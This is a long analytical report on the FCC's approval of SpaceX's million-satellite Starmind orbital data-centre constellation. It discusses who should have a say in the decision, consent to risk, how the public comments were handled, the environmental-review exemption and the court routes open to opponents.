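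Someone also has to find out what the stakes are, and Goodin warns that people would exaggerate theirs if a larger stake earned them more votes. One solution Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle* is to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it between decisions as they like. With 100 points each, the 1,000 winners could spend at most 100,000 points on their project. The losers would outvote them if slightly more than one in 80,000 losers spent a single point. This system removes the incentive to exaggerate but brings back much of the trouble with equal votes. Goodin prefers to give each person one vote for a body that handles many different matters, so that people who care little about one decision care more about another and the differences roughly balance.

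For Starmind, the proportional rule would give more power to people near the poles, where the rings are almost always in view, and to astronomers whose work depends on dark skies. Astronomers would not get extra votes for knowing more, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should have influence by persuading other people. People who can no longer see the stars have a greater stake because they have lost something of their own, but strong disapproval of AI companies owning satellites does not by itself increase a person's stake.

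The proportional rule would also count SpaceX's customers and the towns that might avoid a data centre, because they stand to gain. Lagerspetz takes it as clear that only harms create a right to participate, but counting gains too seems fairer, since a refusal deprives people of them. Nobody knows how large any of these stakes are, so weighting people's say by their stakes can't currently settle the Starmind case.

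### Consent to risk

The complaint that nobody asked the world also rests on the idea that people should not have to bear risks they never agreed to. Consent can be actual, tacit or hypothetical. A person gives actual consent by agreeing in words or by a clear sign such as a signature.

Tacit consent is agreement that a person gives by acting in a certain way, without stating it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who cannot afford to leave has no more consented to stay than a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's objection is even stronger for satellites, because people can sometimes leave a country but cannot move out from under low Earth orbit.

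Hypothetical consent means that people would agree if they were reasonable and well informed. It is a useful test of whether a plan is fair, and it can include people who could not be asked. But it does not involve asking anyone, and Abizadeh notes that an enlightened autocrat's laws could pass it. SpaceX might be right that most people would accept Starmind if they understood the benefits, but those people would still have had no say.

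Requiring actual consent from everyone affected would be unworkable, because nearly everything people do puts someone else at slight risk. A driver endangers every pedestrian on the route, and someone who lights a stove endangers the neighbours. If every pedestrian and neighbour could refuse, nobody could drive or cook. For a global project, even if each of 8 billion people had only a one in a billion chance of saying no, independently of the rest, the chance that all would say yes is about 1 in 3,000. Refusing the project raises the same problem, because some people would then live beside a new data centre on the ground without having consented to it.

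In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson keeps the right not to be put at risk, but allows exceptions when the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because people who accept the danger from other people's cars can usually also travel, receive deliveries and call an ambulance. Starmind is harder to justify this way, because people without internet access could not use its services directly but would live under the same falling debris as its customers. They may benefit from other satellites, for example through storm warnings. That benefit is a reasonable justification for the satellites that provide the warnings, but a much weaker one for a constellation that could put those satellites in danger.

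Contractualists judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits it, a test that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). They compare individuals' complaints one at a time and do not add up many small benefits to outweigh one person's serious loss. They disagree about when to make this comparison in cases of risk. At the upper estimate, falling Starmind debris would injure or kill about 20 people a year. Spread evenly over the world's population, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 400 million per person.

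Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Each person then has only a very weak complaint, which a modest benefit to someone else could outweigh. If the risk is judged by its outcome instead, about 20 people have the strongest possible complaint, and cheaper computing hardly seems an adequate reply. But judging by outcomes might also forbid air travel, since planes sometimes crash on people who never fly. Scanlon answered that a low probability does not weaken the victim's complaint but does affect how much care others must take to prevent the harm. On that view, SpaceX could fly its satellites if it took every reasonable precaution, such as designing them to burn up completely or steering them towards empty ocean. Judging by prospects, however, can excuse any number of deaths if the population at risk is large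 enough.

Neither Hansson nor the contractualists require that anyone be asked. They argue for protecting outsiders and giving them a fair share of the benefits, which may matter more to many people than a vote.

### Who can speak for outsiders?

Eight billion people cannot all attend a hearing, so having a say usually means having someone speak for them. The standard account of representation comes from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which she examined two formal conditions, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation means people give the representative the right to act for them, usually by an election beforehand. Accountability means they can make the representative answer to them afterwards and can remove the representative if necessary. Pitkin thought these conditions were incomplete, because a representative could satisfy both and do nothing useful in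 between. She thought a representative should also act in people's interests and respond to what they want.

Many people who speak for others were never elected to do so. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, and that the people concerned may accept, reject or ignore. The singer Bono, for example, once said he represented many people in Africa who had not asked him to. Astronomers make a similar claim when they speak for everyone under the night sky, as does SpaceX when it tells the FCC what billions of future users need.

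Laura Montanaro argues in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) that a self-appointed representative's claim to speak for others deserves to be taken seriously only if the people affected can authorise the representative and hold it to account in some way, even without elections. They might join an organisation, sign its petition, criticise it publicly or leave. It matters who has these powers, because a group may depend on donors in one country while speaking for people in another.

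Democratic states best meet Pitkin's formal conditions, but only for their own citizens. The US government answers to American voters, who can vote it out over what the FCC does. A Canadian has to rely on the Canadian government to object, and it may give other issues priority in its dealings with Washington. Voters choose a government for its policies on hundreds of issues at once, so the concerns of one Arctic town rarely decide an election. Governments that hold no free elections also speak for their people in international bodies, some of which give every state one vote regardless of its population or how it is governed.

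Scientific societies can legitimately speak for their members. The American Astronomical Society's members, for instance, elect its leaders and can replace them. The society's expertise makes its evidence about the sky valuable, but the public did not choose it and has different interests. For example, payment for extra telescope time would compensate astronomers for much of what they lose, but it would not help people who simply like to look at the stars.

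Campaign groups vary the most in how strong a claim they have to speak for affected people. A group that residents of Inuvik founded, paid for and could leave would have a good claim to speak for Inuvik, and a stronger one than a sincere group in London or California with no members there. Jennifer Rubenstein, whose work Fung and Gray discuss, goes further, arguing that people unaffected by a decision should not influence it, which would count against many international charities. Good intentions do not guarantee good results, as another case in Fung and Gray's survey illustrates. The Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for AIDS treatment in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell. But infant and maternal deaths rose, and some critics argue that the better-paid AIDS work had drawn staff away from other care. People in Botswana had little opportunity to influence the foundation's choices.

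None of these bodies can claim to represent all outsiders. But together they can raise facts and objections that a regulator would otherwise miss, and the regulator can weigh each body's input according to whom that body really answers to. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, claim instead to resemble the population.

### People not yet born

Future people cannot authorise a representative or hold one to account. Lagerspetz concludes that they have no right to participate, because they cannot yet act, and that anyone who speaks for them is a surrogate. Appointing a surrogate may still lead to better decisions. In 1983, Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren suggested reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of posterity. Tännsjö rejects this idea in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, because the voters who would need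 to dismiss a bad representative do not exist.

Tännsjö also argues that present decisions hardly affect distant generations in the usual sense of making someone better or worse off. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries no one alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose we store nuclear waste carelessly and people in the distant future have poorer lives as a result. If their lives are still worth living, they cannot complain that we made them worse off, since with careful storage they would never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Tännsjö still thinks the careless storage is wrong, but he thinks the reason must come from morality in general, for instance from total well-being, and not from any right of those people to a say.

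This argument is weaker for the near future. Starmind's last deployment deadline is in 2040, and many children born in the next few years would have been born whatever the FCC decided, so the decision can leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The argument is stronger for carbon emissions and for debris in high orbits, which could last for centuries.

Counting future people can also change the outcome of a vote. In the 10-cent example, the weighted vote approved the project by 1 billion to 800 million. If the project also cost the next 8 billion people 10 cents each, and brought no further gains, the total against would be 1.6 billion and the project would fail. Because future people cannot vote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees represent their interests in proportion to their stakes. They would give this task to the whole electorate, because most voters have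 some concern for the people who will come after them. That may be too optimistic, since the same voters would enjoy the gains now and leave part of the cost to others.

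## Who approved one million AI satellites, and who was heard?

Staff in the FCC's Space Bureau approved Starmind. The three commissioners did not vote on it, although their chairman, Brendan Carr, announced the result. The "DA" in the order's number, DA 26-1273, stands for delegated authority, which lets staff decide cases on the commissioners' behalf. The FCC handles most satellite licences this way, but most of those licences cover far fewer satellites.

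### From application to licence

SpaceX applied on Friday 30 January 2026. By the following Wednesday the bureau had accepted the application and asked for comments. That step usually takes weeks or months, according to *FCC Fast-Tracks SpaceX's Plan for 1M Satellites. And It Wants Your Thoughts*, a news report that found the proposal preliminary and even rushed.

The proposal was vague. In its technical attachment, SpaceX asked to put satellites anywhere between 500 and 2,000 km up, in shells up to 50 km thick, with different hardware at different heights. The FCC gave the public until 6 March to comment on the plan or petition against it. SpaceX answered everyone in a single document on 16 March, and its opponents then had a week to reply.

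This formal exchange closed on 23 March. SpaceX did not file its list of orbits until May, so objectors had to criticise a design that hardly existed yet. They could still write to the agency afterwards, and on 22 September a space-environment group, CSE, answered a later SpaceX submission in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026). But the timetable in the notice set no period for responding to the new details.

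The orbits in both the May update and the licence stop at 1,002 km, so SpaceX seems to have given up the higher range itself. It is unclear whether objections about debris persuaded it to, but the change benefited people who rely on other satellites, because debris lasts longest in the highest orbits.

Ten months is quick for a constellation of this size. The FCC took two and a half years to rule on second-generation Starlink, and in 2022 the commissioners themselves approved 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 satellites that SpaceX wanted. In January 2026, FCC staff approved another 7,500 and deferred the rest. That November, staff licensed a million Starmind satellites in one order. This is partly because Starlink sells internet access by radio, so more satellites can mean more interference, while Starmind would send most of its data by laser, though using lasers does not reduce the risk of collisions.

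### What the licence allows

Starmind's satellites may use radio only for backup and emergencies, mainly to track and control them, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators in its two frequency bands and accept any interference from them. If its own transmissions cause documented harm, it must stop them immediately until it fixes the problem. It must also report to the FCC twice a year. Similar reports on Starlink list failed satellites and manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

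The most important limit is that the bureau accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 km, where air drag brings dead satellites down sooner. Canales (2026) points out in *Starmind* that SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all of Starmind above that height. (Canales is an industry analyst who used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the licence.) GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) counts four of the six permitted altitude bands above 600 km. SpaceX has a licence for a million satellites but still needs the FCC to accept a debris plan for most of the orbits they would use, so headlines about a million approved satellites are somewhat misleading.

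SpaceX also asked for an exemption from the usual practice of letting old satellites burn up in the atmosphere, so that it could leave some in higher orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. The bureau put off this request, so EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) describes the application as granted in part and deferred in part. An orbit around the Sun would avoid both metal pollution and long-lived debris, but it takes much more fuel to reach.

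The licence also sets deadlines, which match the ITU's schedule for large constellations. The last column below shows how fast SpaceX would have to add satellites if it only just met each deadline, not counting replacements.

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites required | Pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
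| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

Canales calculates that regulators have so far cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. If each launch carries 100 tonnes and each satellite weighs 3 tonnes, that allows roughly 4,800 satellites a year. Since the satellites last about five years, the constellation could not grow beyond about 24,000 at that rate. SpaceX would need permission for many more launches to meet even the 2035 deadline, so for now launch approvals restrict Starmind far more tightly than the FCC's licence does.

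Deadlines are supposed to stop companies from holding frequencies they do not use, but SpaceX's are lenient. The FCC's older rules would have required it to deploy half the constellation within six years and all of it within nine, and to post a bond of up to $5 million that it would lose if it fell short. Under the new rules SpaceX posts no bond. At about $5 per satellite, the bond would have been trivial for a project this large, but without it SpaceX risks very little by asking for more than it expects to build. The licence lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, so it could run until 2048.

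### Who commented, and what came of it

Under the Communications Act, the 1934 law that governs the FCC, anyone can comment on a licence application, but only a "party in interest", roughly someone whom the licence would directly injure, can file a petition to deny it. The petition must include specific facts backed by a sworn statement. If it raises a serious factual dispute, the FCC has to hold a formal hearing. Three organisations petitioned against Starmind: Viasat, Amazon's Kuiper Systems (now Amazon Leo) and the American Astronomical Society. The bureau rejected all three petitions, which means it saw no dispute that required a hearing.

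Viasat and Amazon compete with SpaceX, and neither speaks for people on the ground. Both have satellites to protect from interference and collisions, and an obvious commercial reason to slow SpaceX down. Amazon's position is a little awkward because its founder, Jeff Bezos, also owns Blue Origin, which wants to launch its own orbital data centres. The companies' motives don't make their evidence wrong, and satellite companies can often spot technical weaknesses that the public would miss.

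The astronomers' petition came closer to doing so. After losing, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by a decision that would harm federally funded telescopes and the public's enjoyment of the night sky. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports that the society argued the FCC should consider optical astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked in its comments for a thorough technical review covering launches, re-entries and the combined effect of many constellations on the sky, but did not ask for a refusal.

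Environmental groups objected mainly that the FCC approved the project without an environmental review. Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) quotes Tim Whitehouse of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, who called this "reckless", and Earthjustice lawyer Jan Hasselman, who accused the agency of ignoring the law and trying to hide it "with a holiday filing". The order came out the day before Thanksgiving. The courts would have to decide whether the law required a review.

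Members of the public could also write to the FCC, and some addressed its rules in detail. The organisers of an online petition challenged SpaceX's claim that its system was unique enough to skip the usual competition for spectrum. They sent the FCC evidence that Starcloud had already run AI models on a satellite. The FCC still granted SpaceX its licence without that competition.

Foreigners may also comment, but all three petitions came from organisations based in the United States, and the European Southern Observatory issued its statement only after the decision. To object in time, a Chilean astronomer would have had to respond to a technical application in English, on grounds defined by American law.

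The table shows what became of the main objections.

| Objection | The FCC's answer | What SpaceX lost |
|---|---|---|
| Radio interference | Backup use only, with duties to coordinate and to stop if it causes harm | Little, as it had offered to accept no protection |
| Debris and dead satellites | Accepted the plan only below 600 km; deferred the disposal exemption | Clearance for most of the constellation, for now |
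| Doubts about whether the business would work | Not for the FCC to judge | Nothing |
| Bright satellites and harm to astronomy | Outside its jurisdiction | Nothing |
| Pollution from launches and re-entries | Outside its jurisdiction; no environmental review | Nothing |

It is hard to prove that any particular comment led to a condition, since staff might have set the same limits anyway. But there is a clear pattern in which the FCC acted on objections about radio and debris, which mostly concern other satellite operators, and set aside the ones that mattered most to people on the ground. People who stood to lose a dark sky could not get a condition into the licence, however good their evidence, even though a competitor with a modest commercial interest could.

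### Why the night sky was outside the FCC's power

The FCC had reached the same conclusion four months earlier, when it licensed Reflect Orbital's test mirror, Eärendil-1, despite many comments about the night sky. Carr defended that position in his July letters to Congress, since the agency's licensing power did not come from any authority over light.

This reasoning was harder to apply to the mirror than to Starmind, because Reflect Orbital exists to sell reflected sunlight, whereas for SpaceX's data centres it is a side effect that the company would prefer to reduce. If the FCC cannot consider light when it is the whole purpose of a satellite, it can hardly do so when light is a by-product. The ruling is about what kinds of effect the agency may consider, so the number of satellites makes no difference.

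There is a reasonable legal argument for this position. The Communications Act tells the FCC to grant a licence if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In a 1976 case about the federal power regulator, the Supreme Court held that "public interest" in such a law takes its meaning from the law's purposes and does not let an agency promote the general welfare as it sees fit. The Communications Act's purposes concern communication. A regulator that could refuse a radio licence for any reason it thought important would also have broad power that nobody had voted to give it.

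The FCC's history makes the argument less convincing. The Act does not mention orbital debris either, but the agency has had general debris rules since 2004 because it considers keeping orbits safe to use part of the public interest. Debris is more closely linked to radio than starlight is, since it can destroy the satellites that carry signals. But in 2022 the FCC also required SpaceX, as a condition of its licence, to work with the National Science Foundation to reduce Starlink's effects on optical telescopes. So the commissioners thought then that they could at least require a company to cooperate with astronomers. A similar condition on Starmind would have been a small burden on SpaceX, which already says it aims to make the satellites faint.

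### Whose public interest?

The first section of the Communications Act gives its aim as providing communication services "to all the people of the United States". The public whose interest the FCC must serve is therefore primarily American. The Act does not forbid the agency from considering people elsewhere, and the FCC does take account of US foreign policy when other parts of the government raise it. A complaint from Canada would carry more weight if the State Department took it up, but one made directly by a resident of Inuvik has no clear place in the public-interest test.

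The bureau found that Starmind would serve the public interest because it "advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence" (order quoted in David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*). This is hard to reconcile with the jurisdiction ruling, because leadership in artificial intelligence is no more a matter of radio than the night sky is, yet the FCC counted it in the project's favour. The Act does tell the agency to encourage new technology. Even so, the result is lopsided, because the FCC can count a wide range of benefits but only a narrow range of harms.

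Since July 2026 the rules have also favoured approval. The commissioners replaced much of the FCC's satellite rulebook with Part 100, which follows an approach known as "default to yes". According to the agency's description, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), the rules set "bright-line criteria" for when an application serves the public interest and identify the exceptional circumstances that call for a closer look. An application that meets the criteria starts with a presumption in its favour. Previously, staff had to decide case by case whether a proposal served the public interest.

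This is only a partial break with the past. Since 1983 the Communications Act has required opponents of a new technology or service to show that it is against the public interest. Part 100 extends that approach to applications generally and makes the outcome easier to predict. That helps small companies, which cannot afford years of argument, at least as much as it helps SpaceX. Operators also have a new duty to share data on where their satellites are, which should reduce collisions. All three commissioners, including Anna Gomez, the only Democrat, approved the rules (FCC, 2026).

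What counts as exceptional matters a lot to outsiders. If the criteria cover only radio, debris and ownership, a project could change the sky for everyone and still count as routine. The bureau wrote out a finding for Starmind, so it is hard to tell how much the presumption mattered, but the new rules clearly affected the bond. The FCC order that created Part 100 also opened another round of proposals, including some on orbital debris, so people can still argue for stricter limits there.

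### The case for a quick yes

In its application, SpaceX asked the FCC to skip the processing round, in which the agency collects competing applications for the same frequencies and considers them together. The company argued that delay would also hurt people, because those around the world who would benefit from energy-efficient computing for AI would have to wait longer for it. It said its record of launching satellites quickly made these benefits foreseeable rather than speculative.

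SpaceX's request to skip the processing round is easy to defend. These rounds exist to share scarce frequencies fairly, but SpaceX wanted only backup links with no protection from interference. Another company could start using the same bands the next day, and SpaceX would have to work around it. The promised benefits are less certain. Canales compared four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost from one and a half to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. The FCC said that commercial viability was not its concern, which seems right if SpaceX's investors bear the loss if the project fails, but is harder to accept when those benefits are the reason for the licence.

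Competition with China is another reason for speed. The bureau's published finding mentions American leadership without naming China, but Carr has said that Starmind and its competitors will extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence". Chinese companies are already building in orbit. One of them, ADA Space, launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites in May 2025. If the United States refused to license such projects, other countries might go ahead, and Americans would have the same crowded sky with less influence over it. A US licence at least lets a US agency set conditions on debris.

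That is a good argument against refusing Starmind outright, but a weaker one against attaching conditions, since a limit on brightness would not give anyone the lead in AI. It also depends on orbital computing being worth having. If data centres on the ground remain much cheaper, the country that builds fewer satellites might be better off.

There is also a democratic case for the FCC's restraint. Congress wrote the Communications Act and can change it. If Americans want satellite brightness regulated, their representatives can give the FCC or another agency that job, and voters will know whom to hold responsible. This is a fair answer to an American astronomer, but not to someone in Inuvik, who would have to hope that Americans asked for protection on her behalf.

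### What is still open

The FCC has approved no other orbital data centres, but it is reviewing more applications and, David reports, intends to decide each one "expeditiously". Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space together want about 160,000 satellites. They can now cite Starmind as a precedent, and the agency will probably tell their opponents again that the sky is outside its jurisdiction. Reviewing each application separately also makes it easy to miss the combined effect, which the Secure World Foundation asked the agency to assess.

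By 7 December, opponents of Starmind in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the approval, according to *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026). None appears to have filed a formal challenge yet. They have until late December to ask the three commissioners to review the staff's decision, which they must do before going to court. Anyone who did not take part earlier has to explain why they could not, which may be difficult for the many people who first heard of Starmind when the FCC approved it.

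One accepted ground for review is that staff decided a question of law or policy that the commissioners had never settled. Opponents could make a strong case for this, because the FCC itself called Starmind the first licence of its kind in US history. The commissioners may face the jurisdiction question first in the case of Reflect Orbital's mirror. In August DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, asked them to overturn the company's approval, according to SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026). Either challenge looks unlikely to succeed, since Carr has already defended the agency's position to Congress. The commissioners have no deadline for answering such requests, and a licence normally stays in force while they consider one.

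## Can affected people stop or change a project through courts or votes?

If the FCC's commissioners let the Starmind licence stand, its opponents can take the case to a federal appeals court. The judges would decide only whether the FCC followed the law, not whether a million satellites are a good idea. Much of the legal argument so far concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before taking them. People who live near a planned data centre on the ground can sometimes vote on it.

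### What NEPA requires

NEPA, which became law on 1 January 1970, requires an agency to publish a detailed statement before it takes a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. The statement covers foreseeable effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives (including doing nothing) and any resources the project would permanently use up. If an agency is unsure whether the effects are significant, it can do a shorter environmental assessment to find out. It can also set up categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally have no significant effect and need neither document.

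NEPA does not require the agency to reach a particular decision. The FCC could publish a study finding that Starmind's satellites would outnumber the visible stars and still license them. NEPA gives outsiders information and a hearing, but no vote, veto or compensation.

Even so, more information would have been useful, because the applications contain so little. According to the *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026) from DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, Cowboy Space addressed the brightness of its satellites in two sentences and Blue Origin in three. NASA told the FCC in March that SpaceX had given "minimal details" on how many satellites would burn up in the atmosphere and how many would move to higher orbits. A full study would have required the FCC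 to address such gaps publicly before it decided.

The main argument against these studies is that they take too long. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, complains that opponents have used NEPA lawsuits to delay infrastructure until its builders gave up. A study for the wireless industry, which the FCC cited in its draft order *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), estimated that environmental and historic reviews delayed new equipment by five months, at a cost to mobile operators of more than $2.2 billion over ten years. But those figures are for masts and antennas. The FCC already routinely excluded satellites from review, so exempting them saves much less.

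Since 2023, agencies have generally had two years to finish a full statement. SpaceX has until November 2033 to get its first Starmind satellite working, so a two-year study would not necessarily have made it miss that deadline, though it would have delayed a company that wanted to start at once.

### How satellites became exempt

In 1986 the FCC decided that telecommunications did not generally raise environmental concerns, and it excluded nearly everything it licensed from environmental assessment. The exceptions included building in a wilderness area, threatening an endangered species and putting high-intensity white lights on a mast in a residential neighbourhood. Satellite brightness was not on the list. Anyone could petition for an assessment of an excluded project. If the FCC then decided that the effects might be significant, the licence applicant wrote the assessment.

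These rules were much older than large constellations. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the FCC had not explained why the exclusion was still appropriate for these constellations and had given no guidance on what would count as an exceptional case.

In 2023 Congress added a definition of "major Federal action" to NEPA that excludes "extraterritorial" activities, meaning those with effects "located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". In 2025 the FCC proposed to treat all space operations as extraterritorial. In January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the White House's withdrawal of the NEPA regulations that had applied across the government, and agencies now write their own.

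DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER, represented by the nonprofit Earthjustice, petitioned the FCC on 8 July 2026 to stop licensing orbital data centres until it had studied all the proposals together, including Reflect Orbital's planned mirrors. On 30 September the commissioners voted to cut back the agency's environmental reviews (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). The vote exempted satellite licensing from NEPA, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). FCC staff licensed Starmind eight weeks after the vote.

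Under the old exclusion, the FCC presumed that a satellite was harmless, but people could ask it to reconsider, and it had to give a reason for refusing. Under an exemption, which treats satellite licensing as not a major federal action, they would have no review to request. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Neal (2026) argues in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* that oversight continues because the rules on debris and radio exposure remain. That is true, but those rules do not limit how bright a satellite may be or how much metal it leaves in the air.

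The FCC's draft leaves the effects of launches to the FAA. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements of 13 environmental laws, including NEPA, when it licenses launches and re-entries. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes this as potentially one of the largest reductions in such requirements in decades. The FAA may not be responsible for satellites that burn up anyway. The FCC's draft describes it as licensing controlled re-entries that do not destroy the vehicle, and Starmind's satellites would mostly burn up.

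### Are the effects "entirely outside" the United States?

The FCC published its draft order three weeks before the vote, and the commissioners could still change it. The draft gives two separate reasons for the exemption, so opponents would have to defeat both.

One reason the FCC gave is that space operations are extraterritorial, because a satellite licence takes effect in outer space, which the Outer Space Treaty puts beyond any country's sovereignty. The agency treated light reaching the ground as an indirect result and considered the claims about the atmosphere too vague to count. SpaceX had told the FCC in March that NEPA clearly did not cover satellites in space.

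TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that supported the FCC in two court cases about Starlink, added that courts presume US laws apply only within the country unless Congress says otherwise. *FCC Should Declare NEPA Doesn't Apply to Outer Space Activities* points out that Congress passed NEPA only months after the first Moon landing and could easily have mentioned space. TechFreedom also warned about the effect on competition with China.

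PEER's *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026) disputed SpaceX's position within a week, and the July petition develops the case. The petitioners rely on the word "entirely", since a single real effect inside the United States would bring a project back under NEPA. They list several, including a brighter sky over American homes and harm to birds that navigate by starlight. They also argue that if the satellites were outside US jurisdiction, the FCC could not license them at all. This argument is weaker because a country can regulate its own companies abroad, and the FCC reads "jurisdiction" in this law to mean territory.

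The petitioners seem to be right about the wording. Light from a satellite reaches American soil, whatever the licence was for. The FCC's debris rules also require operators to estimate the danger to people on the ground, some of whom are Americans. If falling Starmind debris caused 20 casualties a year, the upper estimate, slightly under one would be American, based on the US share of world population. That is a small number, but it means the harm would not be entirely outside the country. Dismissing the atmospheric effects as vague is also odd, because the purpose of a study is to investigate effects that are poorly understood.

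Both sides can cite earlier rulings. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey* that NEPA applied to burning food waste at an American research station in Antarctica. Morgan Lewis explains that NEPA applied because officials had made the decision in the United States and no other country was sovereign in Antarctica. The judges compared Antarctica to outer space. But the 2023 definition depends on where the effects occur, not where officials make the decision, so *Massey* may help opponents less than it once did.

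In August 2026 the same court found that extra carbon emissions from a US-backed gas project in Mozambique affected the United States too indirectly to bring the project under NEPA. A satellite that people in Texas can see has a much more direct effect. Judges might treat metal particles high in the atmosphere more like the carbon emissions.

The FCC's other reason may be harder to defeat. NEPA covers an action only if the agency determines that the action is under substantial federal control. The FCC argued that it controls how a satellite uses radio, while the company designs the satellite and decides how to dispose of it. Opponents can reply that Starmind's licence fixes the satellites' altitudes and that the FCC has not yet accepted SpaceX's debris plan above 600 km, which looks like a good deal of control. But Congress left this determination to the agency, so judges would probably defer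 to the FCC more on this than on the meaning of "entirely".

### Who can sue, and what they have won

To sue in a federal court, people need standing, the legal right to bring a case. They must show a concrete injury of their own that the decision they are challenging caused and that a court could remedy. Their complaint must also concern an interest protected by the law they are suing under.

In 2021 the FCC let SpaceX move some Starlink satellites to a lower altitude. Viasat, a competitor of SpaceX, and The Balance Group, an environmental organisation, argued that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required an assessment first. In *Viasat v. FCC* (Katsas, 2022), the D.C. Circuit declined to consider the claim because neither was entitled to bring it. The Balance Group lacked standing. Viasat feared that a Starlink satellite might collide with others and create debris, but the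 court called this "much too speculative", as SpaceNews reported, and held that NEPA did not protect Viasat's business interests.

Someone who sued over debris from Starmind could cite Lewis's study, but without dates for the growth in debris, they would struggle to prove that the danger was imminent enough to count as an injury.

The International Dark-Sky Association, now called DarkSky International, did better in 2024, though it still lost its appeal against the FCC's licence for 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites. In *International Dark-Sky Association, Inc. v. FCC*, Judge Rao (2024) accepted that the group had standing through its members. James Lowenthal, an astronomy professor, described the damage to his research, his teaching and his own enjoyment of the night sky. Another member, Diana Umpierre, said she had also lost information from an assessment that she could have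 shared with the public. People can therefore get into court over a changed sky, at least if they can describe precisely how it harms them.

The association then lost on the main question. According to ELR's case summary, *International Dark-Sky Ass'n, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), the 1986 exclusion covered the licence. The FCC needed an assessment only if it found that the effects might be significant, and the court thought the FCC had reasonably found that they were not. That conclusion would be much harder to defend for a million satellites, but the exemption means the FCC no longer has to defend it.

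A railway case has since weakened NEPA in general. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a Colorado county and several environmental groups challenged the approval of an 88-mile line in Utah that would carry crude oil. The line was in another state, but its trains would pass through the county. The groups objected that the government's study, more than 3,600 pages long, did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. No one disputed the challengers' standing to sue. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the approval. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that courts should defer to agencies on how much to study.

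The effect soon spread to other cases and agencies. In September 2025 a judge rejected a challenge to the FAA's approval of SpaceX's launch site in Texas, deferring to the agency's expertise, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX's FAA Approval of Starbase Upheld in Environmental Suit* (2025). In June 2026 the federal energy regulator announced that it would study the combined effects of separate projects less widely, as Anchondo and Farah (2026) reported in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*. The FCC's draft takes the same approach, despite objections from a group of state attorneys general.

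This is a particular problem for the July petition, which asks for a single study because the harm comes from many constellations together. The petitioners cite *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), in which the Supreme Court wrote that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and their effects add up. The orbital data centre applications fit that description well. But the Sierra Club lost the case because the government had no plan for the whole region the group wanted studied, and the petitioners concede that the FCC may have no programme for orbital data centres either.

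The groups in the railway case disputed the scope of a study the agency had done, while Starmind's opponents dispute whether NEPA applies at all. This gives them one advantage, because since 2024 judges have had to interpret laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. But if the opponents won, they would probably get only an order to study the satellites, and the FCC could license them again afterwards.

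### What someone abroad could bring

Foreigners can sue under American environmental law. In 2002 the Canadian province of Manitoba sued the US government over a pipeline in North Dakota, because it feared that untreated water would carry foreign organisms into its rivers. Manitoba won rulings in 2005 and 2010 that forced officials to study the risk more thoroughly, but it never got to decide whether the pipeline was built. It lost in 2017, when a judge found the new study good enough.

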